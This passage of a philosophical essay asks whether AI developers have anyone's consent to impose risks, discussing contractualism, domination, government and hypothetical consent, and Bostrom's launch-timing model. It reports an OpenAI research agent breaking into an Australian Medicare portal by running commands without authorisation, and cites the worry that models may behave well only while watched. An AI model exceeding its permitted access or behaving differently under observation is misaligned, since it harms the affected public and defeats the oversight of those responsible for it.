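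Looking only at each person's prospects, though, means treating the following two machines alike. One gives each of eight billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of death, so about 8,000 of them will die. The other has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody at once, so almost certainly nobody will die, but humanity might end. Each person's prospects are the same in both cases, yet it is hard to believe that neither machine is worse. A contractualist can reply that the theory covers only what we owe to one another as individuals, and that the end of humanity would be bad for other reasons. That seems fair, but it means that contractualism leaves out part of what worries people about extinction.

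Other contractualists consider the objections people would have once the outcome was known. The child whom the vaccine killed has lost everything, even though her prospects had been excellent. On this approach, a developer that might cause extinction would have to answer eight billion people, each with the gravest possible objection. But if we ignore how unlikely a death was, one pedestrian's death outweighs any number of convenient journeys, and we would have to give up driving.

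Scanlon answered that a low probability of harm doesn't make a victim's death matter less, but does affect how much care she can demand from other people. In his view, a driver who has taken reasonable precautions hasn't wronged a person he hits and kills. Maheshwari and Nyholm describe a similar view held by Rahul Kumar. A drunk driver wrongs a pedestrian even if he misses her, because she is entitled to expect drivers to keep the risk within acceptable limits.

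If that is right, we should ask whether the developers have taken enough care. They test their models before release, but Häggström doubts that these tests can show a model is safe, because no finite number of tests can cover every situation it will meet, and a sufficiently clever model could behave well only while its developers were watching. He concludes that a developer must convincingly show that the risk is small, and that none has done so. This demand seems reasonable even though nobody can prove that a product is perfectly safe. Regulators expect the makers of a new medicine to provide evidence from trials, and they would be unlikely to accept trials in which the medicine could appear safe only because it was being tested.

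### The power to endanger people

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, attacked self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, slashing tyres and throwing rocks. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother said. Her objection is similar to Russell's. But the family came to no physical harm, so Maheshwari and Nyholm ask what exactly she was complaining about.

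Maheshwari and Nyholm base their answer on the republican theory of freedom, which is unrelated to the American political party. On this theory, a slave with a kind master isn't free, even if the master never interferes with him, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The slave is dominated, meaning someone else has power over him that he can't control. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that people can also dominate others by imposing risks on them. A company does this if it can decide at will and with impunity how much danger other people face, and those people have no practical way to avoid it.

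This account fits the farmer's case, since he can't escape the risk and has no influence over anyone in San Francisco. It also gives him a complaint that doesn't depend on whether Yampolskiy or LeCun is right about the odds. Even if everyone agreed in 2050 that the risk had always been tiny, the developers would still have spent years deciding what risks he had to live with, and he would have been relying on their good judgment.

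The developers could reply that their power isn't unchecked, since people can sue them and their investors can replace their leaders. According to Bove, Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to stop racing but can't stop alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If so, they hardly act "at will".

These limits constrain an executive, but they don't give the farmer any control. It makes little difference to him whether one person endangers him on a whim or several people do it because each is afraid of the others. Maheshwari and Nyholm allow that domination comes in degrees, and they intend their account to apply to risks that many people create together. Lawsuits may well deter a developer from causing an ordinary accident, but nobody could sue over human extinction, so developers would have impunity for the worst outcome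 whatever the law said.

Maheshwari and Nyholm also discuss Ms Carrion, a janitor whose employer didn't tell her that she might catch the coronavirus from the offices she cleaned. One could object that her complaint should perhaps be about how much power her employer already had over her, rather than about the risk. They answer that control over her health adds to the employer's power over her hours and pay. The farmer's case is clearer than hers, because OpenAI had no power over him before it started building systems that might kill him.

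A more serious worry is that, on this account, too many acts would be wrong. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park decides by himself to put the people around him at slight risk, and drivers do something similar every day. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that such domination counts against an act without settling whether it is wrong, and that the benefits of frisbees and cars can outweigh it. But then a developer will say that the benefits of AI outweigh it too, and we would again have to compare uncertain benefits with uncertain dangers. A better reply might be that drivers have less arbitrary power than developers. Drivers have to obey traffic laws, and in a democracy the people they endanger can vote to change those laws.

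The account also fits babies poorly. A father who smokes in a small flat endangers his infant daughter, but it would be strange to say that he wrongs her by denying her control over the risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm concede that the wrong in such cases may be something else, such as a lack of care. The same must be true of AI. If the farmer has a newborn child and a developer recklessly risks killing them both, it wrongs the child as well as the father. So imposing catastrophic risks must be wrong partly because of the danger itself, and not only because the developer's power is uncontrolled.

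Money is a poor remedy for the part that does concern power. A developer that sent the farmer a cheque every month could still raise the risk whenever it chose. Maheshwari and Nyholm would rather give people some control over the risks they face, such as through a role in the decisions or through institutions that can hold the risk-takers to account. The farmer can't do much to check OpenAI by himself. A government might do it on his behalf, but the US government has the most power over OpenAI, and he can't vote in US elections.

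## Can governments consent to foreign AI for their citizens?

The farmer in Bolivia does have a government of his own, and governments agree to things for their citizens all the time. Bolivia can sign a trade treaty without asking each farmer. If it could agree to foreign AI in the same way, a developer would need permission from about two hundred governments instead of eight billion people. The argument would run as follows:

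1. Citizens have authorised their government to decide for them.
2. The government has agreed to what the foreign developer does.
3. Its agreement covers the effects that its citizens complain about.

Letting governments consent for their citizens looks more promising than letting users consent for non-users, because a government has a relationship with its citizens that a student in Ohio doesn't have with the farmer. But all three steps have to hold for the same country and the same effect.

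### Who can agree for a country?

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) examine a similar argument, a traditional view that bodies such as the World Trade Organization have the right to make rules if states created them by consenting to a treaty. They object that many of those states are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' human rights. Such a government has no right to speak for its people, so when it consents "there is no legitimacy to transfer". If a general who seized power last year hires an American company to run his country's benefits offices, his agreement does not count as the claimants' consent.

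Buchanan and Keohane think it would be a mistake to treat every government as though it spoke for its people. Doing so might stop powerful states from ignoring weak ones, but it would also give tyrannies a veto over valuable institutions. Buchanan and Keohane add that weak states have a majority in international bodies and generally have more to fear from what powerful states do outside those bodies.

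That answer is less convincing when the powerful party is a company. Weak states have no majority on OpenAI's board, and a rule letting companies ignore a dictator's objections would mostly benefit those companies. The dictator's refusal can matter even if his consent doesn't. A dishonest guardian has no right to sell a child's inheritance, but a buyer he turns down still has no right to take it.

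Democracies have a stronger claim to consent for their citizens. Kenya's elected government may well have the authority to decide which system public hospitals use to sort their patients, even if the nurse in Nairobi voted against it.

Buchanan and Keohane doubt that even a democracy's consent is enough. Voters elect politicians, who delegate to officials, and at some point the voters' influence becomes nominal. International bodies lengthen this chain of delegation, and so does foreign AI. The nurse helps elect a member of parliament, who doesn't choose the hospital's software. The official who does choose it has no say in how the developer trains its next model.

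They do, however, presume that an international body is illegitimate unless it has the *ongoing* consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights, and they suggest that states might have to reaffirm its founding treaty from time to time. Renewing consent seems even more important for AI, since a hospital that approved a system in the spring may be running a different model by the autumn.

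Other philosophers disagree about how much legitimacy should depend on consent. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010) classes Buchanan and Keohane's proposal as functionalist, the view that international institutions exist to achieve certain aims of common welfare. One worry is who chooses those aims. Thomas Christiano gives agreement between states a larger role, provided that they reach it in free and fair conditions. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, replies that international law can have some legitimacy because of the good it does, even if it is neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement.

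Lefkowitz is discussing the laws and institutions that states use to deal with one another. A company that sells something useful isn't yet doing that job, so this conclusion wouldn't support a developer's claim that its medical discoveries justify its power. That claim also wouldn't appeal to consent, because the argument would work equally well if no government had agreed to anything.

### When a government can hardly refuse

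Most governments have agreed to far less than the argument requires. An education ministry may buy chatbots for schools, and a country may let its residents open ChatGPT accounts, but neither decision gives OpenAI permission to build superhuman AI. Bolivia has never objected to a training run in California, but nobody asked it to approve one, so its silence is no better evidence of consent than that of the engineer in San Francisco.

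Even when a government signs an agreement, it may not have chosen freely. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak democracy hardly joins the WTO voluntarily, because staying out would seriously harm it.

Suppose a poor country has too few radiologists, and the only affordable system for reading scans is American. Its health minister signs the contract because patients would otherwise die. Her consent still counts, just as a patient's consent to surgery for appendicitis counts even though he has no good alternative. But his consent covers the operation he needs, and the surgeon can't exploit his position to get permission for experiments on him. Similarly, the minister's signature can justify reading the scans, but a clause letting the developer keep every patient's records for its own purposes would be much harder to justify. Her signature is irrelevant to what the developer does elsewhere.

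Few kinds of pressure make a treaty void under international law. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if one side obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. Some developing countries wanted the article to cover economic pressure too, but the conference that adopted the convention only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. A treaty can therefore be valid even if the weaker state had very little choice.

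Rich democracies can feel short of choices too. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) quotes Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, as saying of AI that "you can't turn it off and pretend it isn't happening", and his defence minister as saying it is not a technology "that we can run away from". Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary committee took evidence that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions can affect the country's access to advanced models, even when the supplier comes from a close ally. The ministers still think they have some power, since they are planning new laws, but they have apparently concluded that they can't keep AI out and are negotiating the terms on which it arrives.

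### Treaties, fumes and seeds

International law already has rules for states that never consented. Under the simplest, Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without that state's consent, much like the doctrine of privity in contract law. If the United States and China made a treaty allowing each other's companies to build superhuman AI, Kenya would have no obligations under it.

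Article 34 prevents other countries' treaties from imposing duties on Kenya without its consent, but those treaties can still affect Kenya. If two countries agree to dam a river, for example, a third country downstream can lose water even though it never joined the treaty.

A different rule covers harm that crosses borders. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, and it ordered controls on the smelter. States now accept a more general duty to take reasonable care to prevent significant harm across their borders, whether or not their neighbours have consented to the activity that causes it.

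The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the details in draft articles on hazardous activities in 2001. A state should assess the risk, tell the countries that might be harmed and consult them about prevention. If they can't agree, the state may still allow the activity, but it must take the other countries' interests into account. The draft covers activities with a low probability of disastrous harm as well as those that will probably do significant harm. That fits the farmer's situation well, since an engineered pandemic might be unlikely but would be disastrous.

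This rule does not protect the translator in Porto, because the draft covers only harm from an activity's physical consequences. The draft is also not a treaty, and it requires governments to take reasonable care, not to guarantee success. Bolivia would struggle to enforce even the underlying duty, because the United States no longer accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Bolivia could sue the United States in that court only if the United States agreed or an existing treaty provided for it.

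The closest thing to national consent is in the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety (2000), which covers living modified organisms such as genetically modified seeds. Before the first shipment of a new kind of seed for planting, the importing country must receive notice and information about the risks. It normally has 270 days to approve the shipment, attach conditions or refuse, and it may refuse even if the science is uncertain. Failure to answer in time does not count as consent.

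A similar protocol for AI could help the nurse. Before offering a new model in Kenya, a developer would have to notify the government, hand over its test results and wait for a decision. Countries can already refuse some products on their own. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country in the spring of 2023, and OpenAI restored it about a month later after making changes. Some Italians still used ChatGPT during the block, because an online service is harder to stop at the border than a sack of seed.

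But even if Bolivia banned every chatbot, a pathogen that somebody made with a model abroad could still reach the farmer. When an organism accidentally crosses a border, the Cartagena Protocol requires only that the state where it escaped warn affected countries as soon as that state learns of the release. States could write a treaty that let each of them veto dangerous training abroad, but one government could then stop everybody's projects, the same problem Hansson finds with giving every individual a veto.

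### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent accessed Australian health systems, though nobody had imported it into the country. It was researching medical spending, and was an internal system without the usual safeguards of public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found it could run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had opened patients' records.

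OpenAI's security staff had documented the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of past training and testing. They emailed the Australian government on 10 September, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, found the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. When Albanese made it public a few days later, he said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and had complained to Altman, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

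A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who began by apologising, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that the company's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if the company had not emailed.

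Australia is about the most favourable case for the argument from government consent, because it is a rich democracy whose government is keen to have OpenAI's investment. But welcoming a company's investment does not mean agreeing to let its unreleased systems into a health portal. A ban on ChatGPT would not have kept the agent out, because nobody in Australia had bought it and it came in through a public web page. For almost three months the government didn't know about the intrusion, so it could hardly have agreed or objected to it.

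After learning of the breach, Australia could repair its own portal, demand an explanation and question an executive who was willing to fly to Sydney. It had no AI-specific rule requiring OpenAI to report sooner and couldn't make Altman attend. It is unclear whether it could have prosecuted anyone. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

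OpenAI changed some of its practices voluntarily. Kwon said the company now monitored models in real time during training, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that OpenAI had told New South Wales about a later intrusion within 48 hours. This is an improvement, but OpenAI still decides how quickly to warn a government and could later choose to take longer.

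On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would replace such voluntary steps with legal duties. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the main duties would require companies to manage serious risks, keep their systems secure, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator could impose penalties. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from an internal review, including one to consider changes to the criminal law. A suggested offence would cover companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. None of this is law yet, and Parliament should receive the legislation in 2027.

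The duties would apply to companies "that wish to operate in Australia", according to ministers quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The Australian government could use that condition to influence AI training in California. The parliamentary committee's final report, as summarised by Piper Alderman, recommends giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. It suggests that companies training abroad could satisfy this through an international network of AI safety institutes.

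OpenAI has a good reason to accept such terms, since it is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney. A developer with no Australian customers or projects could ignore them, and its agents could still reach Australian websites. Bolivia would have less leverage with the same terms, because a developer has much less business to lose there. Even with OpenAI, the proposals would give Australia information and the power to punish, but no chance to refuse a training run abroad.

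### What say governments have now

Albanese said further hacks of government websites had reinforced the need for global standards, according to The Queenslander's *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). Nothing yet gives every country much influence over AI developers, though some governments have considerably more than others.

The European Union has the strongest powers of any foreign government over American developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce serious risks or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover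 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even with these powers, the Commission doesn't have to approve a general-purpose model before its developer releases it, so Europeans can't point to any decision as their consent. The Act also generally excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it would be hard to use against an unreleased agent like the one in the Medicare portal.

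The translator in Porto is better placed than the nurse or the farmer, because she can vote for her national government and the European Parliament. But the rules on general-purpose models cover matters such as safety, documentation and copyright. They don't regulate how fast machine translation may replace her, so even a developer that obeyed them all couldn't claim that Europe had agreed to her replacement on her behalf.

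China has a different kind of influence because the United States regards it as its main rival in AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* that its aims included sharing good practice for testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. After the presidents met in China that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

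If the two governments keep humans in control of weapons, the farmer will be safer, and Bolivia's absence from the talks would be a poor reason to object. But those two governments alone set the agenda, and their countries have the most to gain from getting ahead. Washington could use the incident channel to warn Beijing, but not Canberra.

Bolivia and Kenya have a formal place only at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, no more than two from any one country, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over US opposition. Their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue is open to every member state, and the Assembly scheduled its first meetings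 for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

Neither body can inspect a model or stop its release. The panel could still help a country that can't afford its own AI safety institute, because a health minister who has read an independent assessment is better able to turn down a bad contract. Her consent to AI imports would be better informed, but foreign developers would still not need her consent to train a model.

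### Could American voters decide for everyone?

If American voters understood the risks of superhuman AI and elected a Congress that expressly licensed building it, OpenAI would have a much better answer, at least for Americans, to the question of who gave it the right to go ahead.

It would have no such answer for the farmer, who has never been to the United States and so, on Locke's account, has no duty to obey its laws. The smelter at Trail shows why this matters even if we set Locke's account aside. If every voter in British Columbia had approved the smelter, their votes might have settled how Canadians should share its costs and profits, but the fumes would still have damaged the same fields in Washington State, and the farmers there would have had the same complaint.

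Buchanan and Keohane see a general flaw here, because a democratic government is supposed to answer to its own people, not to everyone whose interests it seriously affects. Since democracies tend to be richer and more powerful than other states, making institutions answer to them can even harm the world's poorest people. Americans might expect higher wages and a military advantage from AI in return for the danger. The farmer would bear much the same danger for a smaller and less certain share of the benefits, so a careful American voter could reasonably accept a bargain that a careful Bolivian would refuse.

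This can't mean that Americans need foreigners' permission for everything they do that affects people abroad. When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, a builder in Nairobi may lose his job, but hardly anyone thinks Kenyans should have voted on the increase. The builder is in much the same position as the old café owner. Lefkowitz defends national decisions more broadly. He thinks countries don't yet affect one another so much that justice between their citizens requires a common legal order that substantially erodes sovereignty.

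Lefkowitz's reasoning may be right about interest rates, but it is less clearly right about a technology that might kill people in every country at once. Someone who accepts the reasoning could still treat superhuman AI as an exception, though the current American government would not. VOA quotes President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

A later president might take the opposite view, and strict American rules could protect the farmer better than the Bolivian government can. He would have good reason to welcome those rules, but he wouldn't have agreed to them any more than to the loose ones, and American voters could repeal them without asking him.

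## Is it enough that people would or should have agreed?

Nobody has asked the farmer in Bolivia about superhuman AI, and neither his own government nor American voters can agree to it for him. A defender of the developers could still say the farmer *would* agree if somebody explained it to him properly. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, meaning the consent people would give under specified conditions, whether or not they have given it.

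Hypothetical consent seems able to cover everyone because it doesn't require anyone to do anything. A user has to open an account and a government has to sign a treaty, but we can ask what anyone would say under suitable conditions, even someone who has never heard of OpenAI. We should be suspicious of this, because a developer could then claim permission from eight billion people without talking to any of them.

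### A contract nobody made

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that the fair principles for a society are the ones people would choose if they didn't know whether they were rich or poor, talented or untalented. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the classic objection, that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

In one of Dworkin's examples, the owner of a painting doesn't know on Monday that it is valuable, and would sell it for $100 if a dealer asked. On Tuesday she learns what it is worth. The dealer can't demand it for $100 on Wednesday just because she would have agreed on Monday.

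In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) explains the objection to hypothetical consent by describing consent as a power. A woman who lets her neighbour park in her driveway uses this power to make his parking permissible. A power has no effect until someone uses it, just as an athlete who stayed at home doesn't get the medal even if she would have won the race.

A follower of Rawls can accept all this, because the imagined agreement is meant to show which reasons people share, not to bind anybody. If people would reject a rule when they didn't know whether they would be the farmer or the head of OpenAI, the rule probably favours one of them unfairly. Kant also treated the social contract as an idea for judging whether a state is legitimate, not as something people had actually agreed to. He thought a law was unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to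 it, such as a law giving hereditary privileges to a ruling class.

This reply is good, but it means the farmer's imagined agreement adds very little to the justification. If he would agree because AI would cure his children, then the cure justifies the risk, and we could have discussed the cure without mentioning his agreement. Enoch discusses this objection at length and adds that imagined consent could still be useful as evidence. A Christian who asks what Jesus would do may find the right answer that way, although the answer isn't right *because* Jesus would do it. But developers have never met the farmer, and this kind of evidence is only as good as our knowledge of the person we are imagining.

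### The unconscious patient

Hypothetical consent does seem to make a difference in some medical cases. In Enoch's example, a woman arrives at an emergency room unconscious and needs a blood transfusion to survive. Doctors normally need a patient's consent, but they may go ahead because she would surely give it if she were awake.

The doctors can presume her consent because they can't ask her, she will die if they wait, and they know enough about her values, since nearly everyone wants to survive. If they find a signed card in her handbag saying that she is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses blood under all circumstances, they may no longer presume her consent, even though the transfusion would do her as much medical good as anyone else. So what she would have wanted matters in itself, not only as evidence of what is good for her.

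Enoch explains this by separating two things people value about running their own lives. One is *sovereignty*, or having the final say. The other, which he calls *non-alienation*, is living in a way that fits one's deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can help with non-alienation but not with sovereignty. The unconscious patient can't have the final say for the moment, so her doctors do the next best thing and follow her values.

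Unlike an unconscious patient, a farmer can be asked for consent. Asking eight billion people would be slow and expensive, but that hardly justifies asking none of them, and some, such as an engineer in San Francisco, would probably reply to an email. Infants can't be asked, but doctors normally speak to the parents before operating on one.

No one will die if the translator's agencies wait a month before buying new software. The case for urgency is much stronger if superhuman AI could cure fatal diseases, because people will die of them while others deliberate. But developers can't offer that cure yet, and they could ask people for consent while they build the system, just as a surgeon can talk to a patient while the hospital prepares the operating theatre.

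The condition about values is the hardest to meet. Doctors can assume that a stranger wants to live, but not that she would risk everybody's life for a chance of living much longer. Even Aaronson and Bengio, two computer scientists who have thought hard about how much risk is acceptable, disagree, and nobody could guess the farmer's answer from theirs.

Presumed consent also has narrow limits in medicine. A surgeon saving an unconscious patient's life may not also remove a harmless mole, and once she wakes up he needs her consent for further treatment. If a developer could presume people's consent in some emergency, that permission would likewise end once they could answer.

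### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the best case that people alive today have reason to accept a high risk. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, she can expect to live a few more months. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds she will gain many healthy years. He argues that we are all in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day, the rest of us will die within decades, and superintelligence might cure every disease and reverse ageing.

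His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it went well, medicine might hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). Suppose that launching superintelligence also has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once. Our expected remaining life is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as

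*x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

In general, superintelligence would lengthen someone's expected life if her risk of dying from it is below 1 − (her remaining years without it ÷ her remaining years with it if she survives).

Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97% risk, because it may be better to wait while researchers make the technology safer. His formula for the best launch date again maximises the expected remaining life of people alive now. If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years. By then the risk would be about 19%, slightly worse than one round of Russian roulette, though Bostrom rejects that comparison. Another year of research would reduce the risk by less than two percentage points, while about 2.5% of people would die of ordinary causes during that year.

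His more detailed models include people's quality of life, how much they discount the future, and the results of safety tests. In these models, the best course is often to reach the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers could learn a great deal from having the real system to study. He says that none of this supports a particular policy on its own, since a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

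He also sets aside the interests of people who don't yet exist, which matters for the comparison with surgery. Everyone in a village will die eventually, but the village isn't dying if children are growing up there. The operation could end the village, yet the calculation counts only the years its current residents would lose.

### Whose numbers?

The paper estimates what would be in people's interests. It doesn't claim that anyone has consented to superintelligence, or that everyone would. To infer hypothetical consent from it, a developer would also have to assume that people would agree to whatever gave them the longest expected life.

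Even people who accept the figures would not necessarily agree to the risk. The simple formula implies that someone offered twice as many remaining years should accept any risk of death up to 50%. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails, even if they were also paid $10,000. He therefore includes models in which extra years matter less to people who already expect many. In these models, waiting longer is generally better, but taking substantial risks is still often worthwhile.

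People also disagree about the figures. Suppose the engineer has 60 years left and thinks superintelligence would give her 80. Her threshold is 1 − 60/80, or 25%. If she also thinks life would be only three quarters as good, perhaps because machines would make all the important decisions, then those 80 years are worth no more to her than the 60 she already expects, and she shouldn't accept any risk.

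Someone who believes the 1,400-year figure could reply that she is underestimating the technology. He may be right, but then he is claiming only that she would agree if she shared his beliefs, and almost anyone would agree to a plan if they shared the beliefs of the person proposing it. Nobody has yet undergone this operation, so there are no results that could settle their disagreement.

Even people with the same beliefs can have different interests. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. A grandfather with ten years left could accept up to a 67% risk of death, but his grandson, who has 70 years left, should refuse anything above 22%. They can't choose separate launch dates. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, although a grandfather who loves his grandson might want to wait.

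The farmer is poor, so on this argument he has more reason to hurry than the engineer does. But he would need to get the medicine, and the paper leaves aside how countries would share the benefits. If rejuvenation never reached the Andes and nothing else in his life improved, he would have 40 years left either way and no reason to accept any danger. But even a one-in-ten chance of getting 1,400 years would bring his threshold back up to 77%. The farmer might find that persuasive, or he might think that a stranger was asking him to risk his life for a small chance of benefit.

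It is risky to guess what someone would choose, even for people who know him well. Bostrom cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up to have excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most, and the people who made decisions on their behalf systematically underestimated how reluctant they were. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value staying alive, but it is also a reason to be careful about presuming consent. If relatives can be wrong about what a patient would choose, an AI company can't be very confident about what eight billion strangers would choose.

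### The patient who says no

A patient may refuse an operation that would probably lengthen her life. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter objected that his comparison to surgery left this out, as though a central planner could decide when to operate without considering what the patient wanted.

Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that his analysis could help her make it. He also said we can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He thinks the process that decides the future of AI probably won't be as legitimate as it could be, so it is useful to know which way to nudge it.

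These are reasonable defences of writing the paper, but they don't give a developer permission to act on it. A surgeon's calculations can help a patient decide whether to consent to an operation, but the surgeon can't consent for her. And even if somebody is going to decide the matter illegitimately, that doesn't give any particular company the right to decide it.

Häggström, who argued that developers need something like collective consent, is much harsher in *Full speed ahead!*. He complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent" and calls the omission shockingly elitist. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what chance of being killed in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to a thousand, most would think you were crazy for asking. Häggström considers it paternalistic to reply that these people are confused about what they really want. He isn't against all paternalism,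 but he would reject it at risks well below a 95% chance of killing everyone.

The charge of elitism seems too strong, since a paper about whether an operation is worth having needn't discuss consent forms. But he is right that a person's interests and her preferences can differ. The case of the Jehovah's Witness shows that doctors have to follow the patient's preferences when they do.

Another critic cited a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to killing a random 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would think that was permissible. Bostrom replied that the model showed only when life expectancy would rise, not what risk was acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ from letting technology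 advance, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. His reply seems right, and it means that an act can raise everyone's life expectancy and still be impermissible without their consent.

### When refusing would be wrong

The philosopher David Estlund asks what people *ought* to agree to, instead of what they would agree to. In Estlund (2005), *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, he imagines a plane crash. A flight attendant trying to help the injured shouts at a passenger, Joe, "You! I need you to do as I say!" It would be wrong for Joe to refuse. But if nobody can have authority over him without his consent, then being despicable enough to refuse frees him from any duty to follow her instructions.

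Estlund finds it hard to believe that people can escape a duty to obey by wrongly refusing to consent. Consent sometimes doesn't count, for example when somebody extracts it at gunpoint. He thinks a refusal can also fail to count when it is wrong to refuse. The person who refused then has the same duty to obey as if they had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent.

The flight attendant can have authority even when she is wrong. If she sends Joe for bandages when he correctly thinks they should secure the drinking water first, he should normally still fetch the bandages. She also doesn't need to ask for his consent. Estlund argues that if Joe's refusal would have had no effect, it can't matter whether he had a chance to refuse. Normative consent could therefore apply to the farmer, even though nobody has asked for the farmer's consent.

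But an invalid refusal doesn't always have the same effect as consent. If a friend has lent you her car several times, it may be wrong not to lend her yours when you aren't using it, but she still can't take it without your permission. Likewise, even if someone were wrong to refuse sex, nobody could go ahead without their consent. By contrast, according to Estlund, if a flatmate never lets you play music, his refusals eventually stop counting and you can switch on the stereo.

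He admits that he doesn't know exactly where to draw the line. But he points out that when someone's wrongful refusal puts them under authority, they have a duty to obey, but nobody is thereby permitted to interfere with their body or property.

That is a serious problem for a developer that wants to use the argument. The farmer's main complaint is that AI might kill him, so OpenAI would need him to waive his claim against being endangered, not to obey its instructions. Even if he had a duty to obey OpenAI, that wouldn't make it permissible to risk his life. The developer might reply that the farmer is like the flatmate, because someone who refuses to accept any risk makes life impossible for everyone else. But the flatmate's duty to put up with some music doesn't extend to serious dangers, such as explosives in the kitchen.

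### Does the duty to agree do any work?

Critics object to normative consent for the same reason they object to other imagined agreements. Joe ought to agree to obey the flight attendant because people are hurt and she knows what to do. Those facts seem to explain why he ought to obey her, so it is unclear why we need to mention consent.

Estlund answers that whether someone already has authority over you is a different question from whether you should agree to give it to them. Suppose a driver asks her passenger to follow her reasonable requests about looking after the car. The passenger may think she has no authority over him yet but still see that refusing would be very rude. On Estlund's view, he has a duty to agree because refusing would be so rude, and that duty gives her authority over him.

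Frank, in *Against Normative Consent*, takes the complaint further by comparing what we have a duty to do with what we are supposed to agree to. If they are the same, the agreement is unnecessary. I already have a duty not to kill you for fun, so nothing changes if I also ought to promise that I won't. If they are different, I have some choice about how to do my duty. If I have agreed to lend each neighbour one garden tool a month, I have to lend something, but I can offer the rake and keep the hedge trimmer. Frank concludes that a duty to agree can't explain why anyone must obey a particular state.

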